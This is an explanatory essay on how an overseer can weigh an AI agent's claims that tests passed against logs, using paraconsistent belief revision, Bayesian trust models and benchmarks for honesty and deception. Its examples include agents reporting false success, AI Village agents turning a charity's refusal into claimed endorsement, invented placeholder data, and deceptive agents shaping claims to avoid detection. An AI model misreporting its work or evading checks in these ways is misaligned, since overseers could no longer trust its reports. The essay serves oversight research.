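External revision fails for classical belief sets because all inconsistent ones are identical. In a paraconsistent logic, inconsistent belief sets can differ, so several philosophers and logicians have rebuilt AGM on such a logic. They disagree about how much of the original theory still holds.

Greg Restall and John Slaney's *Realistic Belief Revision* (1995) changes AGM the least. It replaces classical logic with Belnap's, which Middelburg reports has only minor consequences for AGM. Koji Tanaka's *The AGM Theory and Inconsistent Belief Change* (2005) reaches a more radical result, which Ebrahimi's *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (2017) summarises as revision becoming expansion. AGM removes ¬*s* only to keep the beliefs consistent, so someone who can tolerate an inconsistency can add *s* without removing anything. An overseer who did this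 would accumulate contradictions indefinitely unless they had some other reason to remove a belief.

Priest offers such a reason by treating consistency as one virtue alongside others, such as simplicity and explanatory power. The overseer would compare whole sets of beliefs and choose the best overall, even if it contained a contradiction. Middelburg describes the result as a very general model in which all the AGM postulates fail. That freedom may suit someone choosing between scientific theories, but it is less suitable for an overseer because explanatory power is a poor guide to whether an agent's reports are accurate.

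*AGM-like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (2017), by Rafael Testa, Marcelo Coniglio and Márcio Ribeiro, is closer to what an overseer needs. Some of their logics have a consistency operator, and they define external revision and consolidation for belief sets as well as bases. In these operations, the contradiction is a stage on the way to a consistent set of beliefs. This seems right for a question such as whether a test passed, because someone can usually find the answer.

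In Ebrahimi's own theory, each input pairs a claim with its source, such as (*p*, agent), and has a degree of reliability that depends on both. An agent may be more reliable about which files it edited than about whether its code is secure. Existing beliefs have degrees of entrenchment on the same scale, so the overseer can compare the reliability of an incoming claim with the entrenchment of a belief it conflicts with.

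Adding and removing have different thresholds. The overseer adds a claim if its reliability is above the lowest point of the scale. The overseer removes a belief at a source's request only if that request is more reliable than the belief is entrenched. Take an invented scale from 0 to 4, where the overseer believes ¬*p* with entrenchment 3 because of the log:

| Source affirming *p* | Reliability | Is *p* added? | Can the source get ¬*p* removed? |
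|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sender | 0 | No | No |
| The agent | 2 | Yes | No |
| An independent rerun | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Once the agent's report is on file, the overseer holds both *p* and ¬*p*, and needs a better source to delete either. It is sensible to require much stronger evidence for deleting a claim than for recording one.

Ebrahimi assumes that the overseer already has the degrees of reliability and leaves estimating them to other fields. The theory's contraction also satisfies Recovery, so it has the same problem with discredited sources.

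### A language model as the source

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026, first presented in 2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, built a working program of Belnap's kind, with a language model as its source. For each simple statement, the program queries the model separately on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The two answers form a pair like Jakl's. The program can repeat each query several times and take the majority answer, and it stores the result so that the statement's value can't change during a proof.

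The program reasons in Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, a close relative of Belnap's logic. Allen and colleagues prove that consulting a model in this way leaves the logic *sound* (it derives only what follows) and *complete* (it can derive everything that follows). The proof does not guarantee that the model's answers are true. If the model verifies a false statement, the program reasons correctly from a false premise.

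Allen and colleagues tested the answers themselves on two sets of 400 questions with proposed answers, half right and half wrong. One set came from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the other from SimpleQA (short factual questions). They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. As a baseline, each model simply judged the answers true or false. The table gives the averages for the three larger models. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the true and false categories and has a maximum of 1.

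| Questions | Score, one judgement | Score, two questions | Share given a verdict, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.633 | 0.699 | 58.9% |
| SimpleQA | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58.4% |

Asking two questions produced better scores, but the program gave no verdict when the result was "both" or "neither", and those cases were left out of the score. The baseline had to judge every case. Some, perhaps all, of the improvement could come from skipping the harder cases. A fairer comparison would let the baseline skip the same number of cases. The two-question method also used about twice as many tokens (units of text a model processes) and took nearly three times as long.

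About 30% of the results were "both", but the rate depended heavily on the model. With one style of prompt on SimpleQA, GPT models gave "both" 59.0% of the time and "neither" 0.1%, while Claude models gave "both" 19.6% of the time and "neither" 30.4%. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from the models. A "both" here means that a single source has contradicted itself, whereas a conflict between a report and a log involves two sources. If a monitor based on one model returns "both", the overseer should suspect the monitor before concluding that each side has strong evidence.

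The program was better at containing errors. Allen and colleagues gave it 200 facts about medicines and 28 rules, some of them deliberately wrong, such as one implying that Valium is not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements, asked GPT-4o about each, and found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule implied were non-addictive. A classical program could have derived anything from these conflicts, but this one identified the disputed conclusions and could still use the others. A full error analysis remains future work, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors GPT-4o missed.

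The whole run took 760 seconds, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model to supply evidence. In the phase that derived the new statements, the contradiction-tolerant logic itself took 0.006 seconds.

An overseer could use such a program to check an agent's general technical claims, because a model may have learned in training that a proposed explanation is impossible. The program would be much less useful for the failed test, because the training data includes the fact that opioids are addictive but nothing about this morning's test run. Allen and colleagues expect "neither" for unfamiliar names such as "compound7" and suggest supplying relevant documents with the question. For *p*, that document is the log, which the overseer can read directly.

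Allen and colleagues also disagree with Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro about what a contradiction is. They regard "both" as a legitimate state that reflects the model's own inconsistency, and they see no need to repair it. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe what a model would affirm or deny. But an overseer wants to know whether the tests passed, and "both" leaves that unresolved.

### Does "both" only postpone the decision?

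A classical logician would object that either all the tests passed or they didn't, and that writing "both" only delays finding out which. Fulda, in *A Classicist's Note on Two-, Three-, and Four-Valued Logic*, accepts four-valued logic as the logic of beliefs about reality, but keeps two-valued logic as the logic of reality itself. On this view, the overseer can keep classical logic, because "the agent affirmed *p*" and "the log recorded *not-p*" can both be true.

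Careful bookkeeping in classical logic can apparently achieve much of what paraconsistent logic does. Allen and colleagues note that questions of validity in their logic can be translated into classical ones by pairing each predicate with a second one that records whether a source has refuted it. Middelburg also mentions a version of AGM for Belnap's logic that works through a translation into classical logic.

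The best answer is to accept all of this and defend postponing the decision. If a rerun takes ten minutes, there is little reason to choose between the claims before it finishes. Meanwhile, the result is marked "both", so everyone who reads the file can see that it is in dispute, and the logic lets them go on using everything else. A team could build this out of classical sentences about sources, but it would have to work out how affirmations and denials combine in longer sentences, which Belnap's tables already specify.

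The answer doesn't justify using "both" as a measure of the evidence. With the log error rates from the opening example, the overseer's credence that all tests passed was about 0.04, and a file that records only "both" doesn't show how one-sided the evidence is. If the release is due at five o'clock and the rerun hasn't finished, the overseer has to act on the available evidence, which requires estimating how reliable each source is.

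## Weighing sources by their reliability

An overseer who has to act before a rerun finishes must decide how much to trust the agent and how much to trust the log. Logicians have approached this by asking which questions a source can answer. Others assign each source a degree of reliability and adjust it after every report.

### Trust on some questions only

A doctor diagnoses a patient with a throat infection and adds that the jewel in the patient's necklace is not a diamond. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, think the patient should believe the diagnosis and mostly ignore the remark about the jewel. Their *trust-sensitive revision* produces this result by sorting *states*, complete descriptions of how things might be, into groups. The overseer trusts a source only to tell apart states in different groups.

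Let *u* be "the agent updated the parser", and suppose the overseer trusts the agent about its own edits but not about test results. The four possible states then fall into two groups:

- *u* and *p*; *u* and ¬*p*
- ¬*u* and *p*; ¬*u* and ¬*p*

When the agent writes "I updated the parser, and all tests passed", the overseer finds every group that contains a state where the message is true, which here is only the first group. The overseer then picks the most plausible of all the states in that group. Given the log, this is "*u* and ¬*p*", so the overseer accepts that the agent updated the parser but still believes, based on the log, that not all tests passed.

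This is a form of selective revision, with the groups determining which part of a message the overseer accepts. If every state has its own group, the method is the same as AGM revision, and if all the states are in one group, the overseer learns nothing from the source.

Booth and Hunter show that a source can sometimes gain by passing on misleading information. In the parser example, suppose the tests passed yesterday, so the overseer assumes they still pass if nobody has touched the parser. If an agent falsely reports "I left the parser alone", the overseer comes to believe *p* without trusting the agent on *p*. Trusting an agent only on some questions therefore gives little protection when the overseer draws conclusions from its answers.

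The groups are also symmetric, so if the overseer doesn't trust the agent to tell passing from failing tests, a report that a test failed carries no more weight than a report that all tests passed. That seems wrong for an agent that tends to overstate its success, since its admissions of failure deserve more weight than its claims of success.

*Belief Revision and Trust* (Hunter, 2014), an earlier version, adds degrees of trust to settle conflicts between sources. For each source, the overseer assigns every pair of states a number for how far they trust that source to tell the two apart. When reports conflict, the overseer raises a threshold and ignores every distinction at or below it, until the remaining reports are consistent. If the agent scores 1 on test results and the log scores 2, a threshold of 1 removes the agent's claim and keeps the log's. But the same threshold applies to every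 subject. If the agent also scores 1 on its own edits, the overseer resolves a dispute about the tests but also loses the agent's undisputed report about its edits to the parser.

### Inferring expertise from reports

Someone still has to decide which questions each source can answer. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, infer this from the reports with the help of one completely reliable source, which in their example is a blood test. A doctor who contradicts the test on one patient may lack expertise on the condition, which is a reason to doubt the same doctor's diagnosis of a second patient.

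A source has *expertise* on *p* if it can tell every state where *p* is true from every state where *p* is false. A report is *sound* if the source cannot tell the actual state from some state where the report is true. Singleton and Booth assume that sources make only sound reports, so a source that reports something false has no expertise on it.

Here the log corresponds to the blood test and the agent to the doctor. The agent reports that all tests passed for each of two tasks, but the log for the second is missing. The overseer assumes that sources have expertise unless the reports rule it out.

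| Latest evidence | Task 1 | Task 2 | Agent's expertise on test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success on both | Passed | Passed | Assumed |
| The log records a failure on task 1 | Failed | No view | Ruled out |
| A second agent reports a failure on task 2 | Failed | Failed | Ruled out |

The log doesn't cover task 2, but it changes what the overseer believes about that task by showing that the first agent was wrong about the same kind of question. That agent's report was the only evidence that task 2 succeeded. The second agent has no errors on record, so the overseer believes it. The order of the reports doesn't matter, which avoids the bias towards the latest message that the Success postulate creates.

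Suppose two agents disagree about task 1 and there is no log. The first agent then reports success on task 2, and nobody contradicts it. Singleton and Booth prove that a broad class of methods with a fixed plausibility ordering cannot always accept such a report, even when the overseer has no reason to reject it. They therefore define another method, in which each report makes it less plausible that its source lacks expertise. With this method, the overseer accepts the report on task 2 but also sides with the first agent on task 1, because that agent has made two reports and its rival only one. An agent could win a dispute by reporting more often, so an overseer whose agents report often would do better to suspend judgement.

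The model's most important assumption is that sources are honest, so false reports come only from sources that overstep their expertise. If an agent saw the failure and reported success anyway, an overseer using the model would wrongly conclude that the agent can't read test results, and would go on believing what it says about the parser. Hunter points out that a source suspected of dishonesty needs different treatment, since there is little reason to believe any part of its message.

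The model also assumes that expertise is the same in every task and that the log is always correct. If the log for task 1 was mislabelled, no later report can restore the agent's standing, because the model treats every log entry as permanent knowledge. The overseer can only believe that a source has expertise, believe that it lacks expertise, or have no view, so one false report in a hundred has the same effect as fifty.

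### Updating credence and trust together

The philosopher Erik Olsson proposed a probabilistic model in 2011 that allows for degrees. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, give its two central equations. Let *x* be the probability that the agent's report is correct, whether or not the tests passed. The overseer doesn't know *x*, so spreads belief over its possible values with a distribution *τ*, whose mean E[*τ*] is the overseer's expected trust. After the agent reports *p*, the new credence is

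P′(*p*) = E[*τ*] P(*p*) / *D*

and the new distribution is

*τ*′(*x*) = *τ*(*x*) · [*x* P(*p*) + (1 − *x*)(1 − P(*p*))] / *D*

where *D* = E[*τ*] P(*p*) + (1 − E[*τ*])(1 − P(*p*)), the probability that the agent would report *p*.

The first equation is Bayes' rule with expected trust in place of a known accuracy. The second gives more weight to values of *x* that made the report likely, which are the low values if the overseer thinks *p* improbable.

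Suppose the overseer has a credence of 0.1 in *p* after reading the log but before reading the report. Let trust follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with mean 8/(8 + 2) = 0.80. Then *D* = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the credence in *p* rises to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31.

To find the new expected trust, consider what the overseer would do with certainty about the tests. A correct report adds 1 to the first number of the Beta distribution and an incorrect one adds 1 to the second. If *p* were known to be true, trust would rise to 9/11, about 0.818, and if *p* were known to be false, it would fall to 8/11, about 0.727. The overseer's new credence is 0.31 that the report was right and 0.69 that it was wrong, so the new expected trust is

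0.31 × 0.818 + 0.69 × 0.727 ≈ 0.755.

After the agent's report, the overseer still thinks that a test probably failed, but is less sure than before. The overseer also trusts the agent somewhat less, though the loss of trust is smaller than it would be if a rerun had proved the agent wrong. Both changes are reasonable when a fairly reliable source contradicts the record.

### Outcomes and beliefs

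Von Sydow and colleagues call a method of judging a source's reliability *outcome-based* if it uses known results, and *belief-based* if it uses the overseer's current credence. The outcome-based method suits a pregnancy test, because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant, and researchers can count how often the test was right. The belief-based method is for cases where the truth never becomes clear, or not soon enough. For example, someone who hears a stranger assert that the Earth is flat will trust the stranger less without first measuring the Earth.

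The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Von Sydow and colleagues raise the objection that an outcome also needs justification, since nobody observes a pregnancy directly, only a belly and later a baby. A rerun of the tests could be faulty too. But they still think the distinction is useful in practice, and it clearly is for an overseer. An overseer who treats the log as a known outcome lowers trust in the agent to 0.727, while one who allows for errors in the log lowers it to 0.755. The gap is small after one report, but if the logging software regularly mislabels results, the first overseer will keep blaming the agent for the software's mistakes.

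The belief-based method has a more serious weakness, which appears when the agent repeats itself. Suppose it claims success in its final message, again in a saved summary and a third time in the description of its code changes, and the overseer applies Olsson's equations to each:

| Claims of success | Credence in *p* | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.739 |
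| 3 | 0.80 | 0.744 |

By the third claim, the agent has persuaded the overseer that the tests probably passed. The claim now agrees with what the overseer believes, so the overseer trusts the agent more.

### What simulations found

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test how well people would do if they followed this method. Each simulated observer started with an expected trust of about two thirds and received ten reports on one question from a single source. For comparison, other observers kept their trust fixed at about the same level. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 1, ran the simulation 1,000 times for each setting, and measured how far the final beliefs were from the truth.

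Updating trust hardly helped, and when sources were right more than half the time, the observers who updated their trust did slightly worse on average than those who never changed it.

With sources that were usually wrong, both kinds of observer ended up with badly mistaken beliefs. Olsson's model can represent such a source, because *x* can be below 0.5, but the observers did not discover that the source was unreliable. Suppose a test has failed, an observer starts with a credence of 0.5 in *p*, and the source always reports the opposite of the truth. The first "all tests passed" raises the credence to two thirds. Every later repetition agrees with what the observer now believes, so it raises the observer's trust in the source. The observer can see only that the source is consistent, which would also be true of a source that was always right. Starting with a trust of 0.5 doesn't help, because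 the source's reports then have no effect on the credence.

Hahn and colleagues also ran simulations in which the observers knew how often claims of this kind were true. This improved their trust estimates and gave them an advantage over observers with fixed trust, though large errors remained across much of the range. An overseer with a log is better off than the isolated observers, because a credence of 0.1 is already informative. The first false claim then lowers trust, as it should, but the table of repeated claims shows that a starting credence alone doesn't protect the overseer for long.

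The order of the reports also matters under Olsson's equations. Suppose the overseer again starts with a credence of 0.1, and the agent claims both that all tests passed and that a test failed. With fixed trust, the two claims cancel out and the credence returns to 0.10. With Olsson's equations, it ends at about 0.126 if the claim of success came first and 0.109 if the admission of failure did. The difference is small here, but there is no good reason for the order to matter.

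Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated networks of 50 observers over 50 steps. The observers judged a claim that was in fact true, and they could share their opinions once they were confident. With sources that were right 66% of the time, communication usually helped, and observers who updated their trust approached the truth faster at first. Observers with fixed trust later overtook them. In one run, the updating observers split into two camps with opposite beliefs and stayed split.

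The equations explain the split: once an observer's trust in a source falls below 0.5, a report of *p* lowers the observer's credence in *p*, so each camp could treat the other's reports as evidence for its own view. A group of automated monitors that rated one another by agreement could get stuck this way. A single overseer with an expected trust of 0.4 would take an agent's admission that a test had failed as evidence that every test had passed. An overseer who uses this model for agents' reports should at least check whether trust has dropped below 0.5 before accepting such a conclusion.

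### A reliable source or a random one

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a different model in 2003. In theirs, a source is either perfectly reliable or its reports have nothing to do with the truth. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare it with Olsson's. Let *w* be the probability that the agent is reliable, and let *a* be the probability that it would report *p* if it were unreliable. After a report of *p*,

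P′(*p*) = P(*p*)[*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*] / [P(*p*)*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*]

*w*′ = P(*p*)*w* / [P(*p*)*w* + (1 − *w*)*a*]

To match the earlier example, take *w* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5. The chance of a correct report is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the credence in *p* again rises from 0.1 to 0.31. But *w* falls to 0.23, so the chance that the agent's next report is correct drops to about 0.62, compared with 0.755 in Olsson's model. If the overseer learns for certain that a test failed, *w* falls to zero, because a perfectly reliable source never errs.

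That is too harsh for most AI agents, which get many things right and some wrong. Merdes and colleagues describe the model as a minimal one, for a source a person knows almost nothing about. It would suit the first report from an unfamiliar agent better than the hundredth.

The model has one clear advantage for an overseer, the number *a*. Merdes and colleagues set it to 0.5, but an unreliable coding agent is much more likely to claim success than failure, whatever happened. If *a* is 0.95 and *w* is still 0.6, a claim of success is only about 2.6 times more probable when the tests passed than when one failed, while an admission of failure is 31 times more probable when a test failed than when they all passed. Neither the groups of states nor Olsson's equations, in the form given here, can represent this difference.

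The two models also differ on contradictory reports from one source. If an agent reports success, then failure, then success again for the same run, Bovens and Hartmann's model implies that the agent is unreliable, and the overseer's credence in *p* returns to its value before the reports. In Olsson's model, many levels of accuracy could explain the same sequence.

This difference comes partly from how researchers have applied the models. They have used Bovens and Hartmann's model to process all the reports in a single calculation, so the order can't matter. With Olsson's model, they have updated after each report and started the next update from the result. Merdes and colleagues point out that this shortcut loses information. After a surprising claim of success, the overseer should think that either the tests passed and the agent is good, or a test failed and the agent is poor, but that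 link is lost when credence and trust are stored as two separate numbers.

The remedy is to keep every report and recalculate from the start whenever a new one arrives. Merdes and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people, but it should be easy for a monitor that already stores each report as an event. They also object that the final credence then depends only on the trust the overseer had at the beginning, so the overseer never really uses what the reports reveal about the source. This objection seems weaker with several tasks. If a rerun proves the agent wrong on one of them, the recalculation gives less weight to its claims about the others.

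Recalculating does not correct for repetition, however. A single calculation with the same starting numbers still counts the three claims of success in the table as separate pieces of evidence, so it only lowers the credence from 0.80 to 0.77.

### How much to trust the log's stated error rates

Logs can also be wrong, and the overseer may have only someone's word for how often. In the opening example, logs recorded a failure in 95 of 100 runs where a test failed and in 1 of 100 where none did. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, study someone who is given such rates but is unsure they are right. This person combines the stated rates with an alternative, weighting each by how much they trust it.

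Suppose the overseer is 90% sure of the stated rates and gives the other 10% to the possibility that the logging software is broken and records a failure half the time, regardless of the tests. The chance of a recorded failure is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905 if a test failed, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059 if none did. The likelihood ratio drops from 95 to about 15. For an overseer who started with a credence of 0.8 in *p*, this fairly small doubt about the log raises the final credence about fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.21.

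The log entry also changes how far the overseer trusts the stated rates. An overseer who expected success finds a recorded failure surprising, and a broken logger would explain it fairly well, so their trust in the rates falls from 0.90 to 0.78. For an overseer who started with a credence of 0.2 in *p*, the same entry raises trust in the rates to 0.93. The overseer who trusted the agent's report has therefore become more suspicious of the log. Noor and Yang show that correct Bayesian reasoning can produce a form of confirmation bias in this way. Both overseers could test whether the logging software works by planting a known failure in the test suite.

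A strange error message might be 95 times more likely after a failed test than after a passed one, yet rare after both. An overseer who fully trusts these rates treats the message like any other evidence with a ratio of 95. An overseer who has some doubts about them should consider whether a broken logger would produce such messages more often. If it would, the message may be stronger evidence about the logger than about the tests.

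### When two witnesses are really one

An overseer can multiply the likelihood ratios of a report and a log entry if the two are independent evidence. D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, illustrates this with two kinds of box, one containing only white balls and the other containing one white ball and twelve black ones. Drawing a white ball favours the first kind by 13 to 1. If someone puts the ball back, shakes the box and draws white again, the evidence is 13 × 13 = 169 to 1. But if two people look at the *same* ball and both say "white", the evidence is still 13 to 1, assuming both can see colours, because there has been only one draw.

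In general, the probability of getting both the report and the log entry if the tests passed is

P(*l* and *r* | *p*) = P(*l* | *p*) · P(*r* | *l* and *p*)

and the same holds for ¬*p*. Multiplying separate likelihood ratios replaces P(*r* | *l* and *p*) with P(*r* | *p*), which is valid only if, once it is settled whether the tests passed, the log entry makes the report no more or less likely.

That is rarely true of an agent and its log. The test program prints a result, the log stores it, and the agent reads it and writes a report. Suppose the program always prints "all passed" when the tests pass, but also prints it in 10% of runs where a test failed, because it skips tests that crash. The log copies the printout exactly. The agent reports success whenever it reads "all passed", and in 30% of the runs where it doesn't.

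If the log and the report both indicate success, the log entry favours *p* by 10 to 1. The report alone favours it by 1 to 0.37, or about 2.7 to 1. Together they still favour *p* by only 10 to 1, because when the log entry is "all passed", the agent is certain to report success whether or not the program skipped a test. The report therefore adds no evidence to the log, and multiplying the two ratios to get 27 to 1 would be a mistake.

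The same reasoning applies when the log and the report conflict, and it changes the main result of Olsson's example, where the agent's claim raised the credence in *p* from 0.1 to 0.31. That increase is right if the agent had its own access to the facts, such as a second test run that the log missed. If all the agent knew came from a printout that the log copied exactly, the credence should stay at 0.1, because the overseer has already seen everything the agent saw. The claim is then evidence only about the agent, and close to conclusive evidence that it misreported the printout. If the log may have miscopied the result, the claim can again be evidence about the tests, because the agent might have read the correct result.

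Shared causes also affect whether a second source can rescue the first. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust in a source that makes an unlikely claim falls at first and recovers if other sources make the same claim. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch supports this model as a description of how people revise their trust. With the numbers used above (*w* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 and a starting credence of 0.1), the calculation for several agents runs as follows:

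| Agents reporting success | Credence in *p* if they are independent | Probability that the first is reliable | Credence in *p* if the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

Reports from three agents would be enough to overturn this log if the agents were independent, but would count as one report if the agents had passed the same summary from one to the next. Most real cases are probably in between. Two agents built on the same model may misread an ambiguous printout in the same way even if they never communicate, and an agent's thinking trace and its report can both contain the same misreading.

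D'Agostini emphasises that beliefs should respond to how someone acquired the evidence as well as to the facts themselves. An overseer can apply this by looking for a single fault that would make both sources wrong. If the agent can edit the log, it could falsify both, so a log that agrees with its report adds little. Rerunning the tests on a separate server rules out this tampering, along with errors in the agent's reading or the original logging software. But if the test program skips crashed tests, the rerun would skip them too, so the overseer also needs to check that the number of tests run matches the number in the suite.

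## What a single contradiction shows about honesty

A careful overseer can establish that a report is false without learning whether the agent believed it. Suppose a rerun on the right version confirms that a test failed, so the log was right and the report "All tests passed" was wrong. It is tempting to continue like this:

1. The report is false.
2. The agent had the record of the failure in its *context*, the text it could draw on while writing.
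3. So the agent judged the report to be false when it wrote it.
4. So the agent was dishonest.

The overseer can check the first two steps against the records. Step 3 is about the agent's judgement, which appears in neither the log nor the message. To reach it, the overseer needs two more sentences:

- *H*: if the agent reported that *p*, it judged that *p*.
- *J*: if the log records a failed test, the agent judged that ¬*p*.

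*H* and *J*, together with *r* and *l*, imply that the agent judged both *p* and ¬*p*. If that is impossible, the overseer has to give up *H* or *J*. Calling the agent dishonest means giving up *H*, but so far the overseer has given up only *R* and still accepts *H*.

Some published definitions come close to treating a contradiction with the record as deception. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, defines deception as goal-directed misrepresentation and requires a discrepancy between what the agent expresses and "either its available information state or its underlying environment state". An agent that overlooked a failure in its context and reported success would meet the discrepancy requirement, so whether it counts as deceptive depends on how evaluators decide whether the misreport served a goal.

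### How an agent can believe a false report

The record of the failure may have left the context before the agent wrote its report. In a long run, the software around the model drops or summarises older text to make room. Xiao and colleagues point out that an agent which loses an observation this way may form a mistaken judgement and report it faithfully. The overseer can't detect this from the full execution log, which still contains the failure, and needs to know what text the model received at its last step.

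An agent can also misread the evidence it has. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a case from the AI Village, a project in which agents from several developers pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and a group chat. Several Claude agents were emailing charities about a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. One charity, Heifer International, politely declined. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this counted as "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

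Opus 4.1 had received and understood its own rejection from Heifer. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim, and Tekofsky found no stated intention to exaggerate. This suggests another way to resolve the contradiction between *H* and *J*, which is that the agent had no single judgement. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* (2026) likewise notes that a model may hold a belief at one point in a text and lack it at another.

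An agent can make the same false report by relying on an out-of-date result. Suppose the test suite passes, the agent edits the code, and a second run fails somewhere in a very long printout. If the agent reports the first result, it is wrong about which version of the code that result applies to, and it may not have noticed the failure.

Careless summaries introduce errors more gradually. An agent may note that "all tests passed except one, probably unrelated", and a later summary may shorten this to "tests pass". Tekofsky found that OpenAI's o3 was unusually prone to inventing placeholder data and later treating it as real. When it got stuck creating a Twitter account, for example, it proposed a made-up name and password. By the time such a detail reaches a report, the agent's notes may contain no sign that it was invented.

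### The definition of an honesty bug

Xiao and colleagues build the missing step into their definition. An *honesty bug* occurs when a model or agent that is required to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its own judgement at the time. In symbols,

HB(*x*, *y*, *j*) = 1 if *F*(*x*) = 1 and, for some claim *q*, σ(*j_q*, *q*) ≠ σ(*y*, *q*); otherwise it is 0.

Here *x* is the task and its context, *y* is the output, and *F*(*x*) is 1 if the task requires faithful communication. *j_q* is the judgement the model holds when it makes its final claim about *q*, after any earlier changes of mind. σ is 1 for affirming *q* and 0 for denying it. Both stances must be definite, so a report that merely sounds more confident than the model was does not count.

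In the failed-test example, σ(*y*, *p*) is 1 because the agent reported that all tests passed. If the agent noted the failed test in its thinking trace immediately before the report, σ(*j_p*, *p*) is 0 and there is an honesty bug. If the overseer has only the log and the report, σ(*j_p*, *p*) is unknown, and Xiao and colleagues call the report factually incorrect and the verdict on honesty *inconclusive*.

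They also exclude an agent that claims to be a villager while playing a werewolf in the party game Werewolf, because the rules permit deception and *F*(*x*) is 0. A model that invents a reference and judges it to be real is wrong but not dishonest. When an agent delegates work, only the judgement of the model responsible for the claim counts. If a helper agent falsely reports that the tests passed and the main agent believes it, the main agent's report contains no honesty bug, though the helper's may.

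An entry of "inconclusive" means that nobody has established the agent's judgement, so it doesn't clear the agent. An entry such as "agent lied about tests" would hide this from whoever reads the file next.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers can measure honesty only if they have some way of finding out what a model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this for factual questions by comparing a model's belief *B*, its statement *S* and the truth *T*. A model is inaccurate if *B* differs from *T*. It lies if *S* differs from *B* and it intends the receiver to believe *S*. In the running example, where a test did fail, the two can come apart in either direction:

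| Agent's belief | It reports a pass | It reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| All tests passed | Honest but wrong | Dishonest, though the report is true |
| A test failed | Dishonest | Honest and right |

An agent might end up in the top right cell if it wanted a reason to keep working. An overseer who only compared reports with logs would count that report in the agent's favour.

MASK contains 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and yes-or-no propositions get two further indirect questions. If these answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief and doesn't count a lie. A language model extracts the position from each answer, and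 a program compares them. On 150 examples, this procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). The models date from 2025 and earlier, so the correlations may no longer hold. Even if they don't, an overseer can't conclude that a new model is more honest just because it makes fewer mistakes.

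The method is hard to apply to the failed test because this morning's result exists only in the context of one run, whereas a model carries its knowledge of the poverty rate from one conversation to the next. An overseer who saved that run could start several copies from the point just before the report and ask each one neutrally whether all the tests had passed. If every copy said no, that would be good but not conclusive evidence that the agent had judged *p* false. The question itself might make a copy look back at a result that the original had overlooked.

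### Three hypotheses about the agent

An overseer who can't determine the agent's judgement can still estimate how likely dishonesty is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is of one of three kinds. An accurate agent seldom contradicts the log, and when it does, the log may be at fault. A careless agent often misses or garbles results. A deceptive agent sometimes reports success while judging that it failed. The overseer starts with the credences in the second column and then finds a contradiction between the report and the log:

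| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a contradiction | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.23 |
| Careless | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.67 |
| Deceptive | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.15, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The credence in deception has doubled, so the overseer was right to become more suspicious. But carelessness is almost seven times as probable as deception. The contradiction slightly favours carelessness over deception, with a likelihood ratio of 0.40 to 0.30. These likelihoods are plausible if a deceptive agent avoids claims that are easy to refute from a log.

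The 0.10 is the probability that the agent is deceptive. The probability that this report was a lie is lower, because deceptive agents also make honest mistakes.

Now suppose the overseer opens the thinking trace and finds an admission that a test failed. After a contradiction, let the chance of finding one be 0.001 for an accurate agent, 0.02 for a careless one and 0.5 for a deceptive one. Using the exact credences from the table,

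P(deceptive | contradiction and admission) = 0.10 × 0.5 / (0.233 × 0.001 + 0.667 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79.

The probability of carelessness falls to 0.21 and that of accuracy to less than 0.01. The admission is 25 times more probable from a deceptive agent than from a careless one, so it distinguishes the two, which the contradiction could not do.

The 0.02 chance for a careless agent is suitable if the admission appears in the trace just before the report. If the agent noted the failure hours earlier and then worked on other things, it may have forgotten the failure or thought it had fixed it. Raising the chance to 0.10 would lower the credence in deception to 0.43.

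If the trace contains no admission, the credence in deception falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, its starting value. The overseer has learned that the report was false but has no more reason than before to think the agent deceptive.

### What a thinking trace is worth

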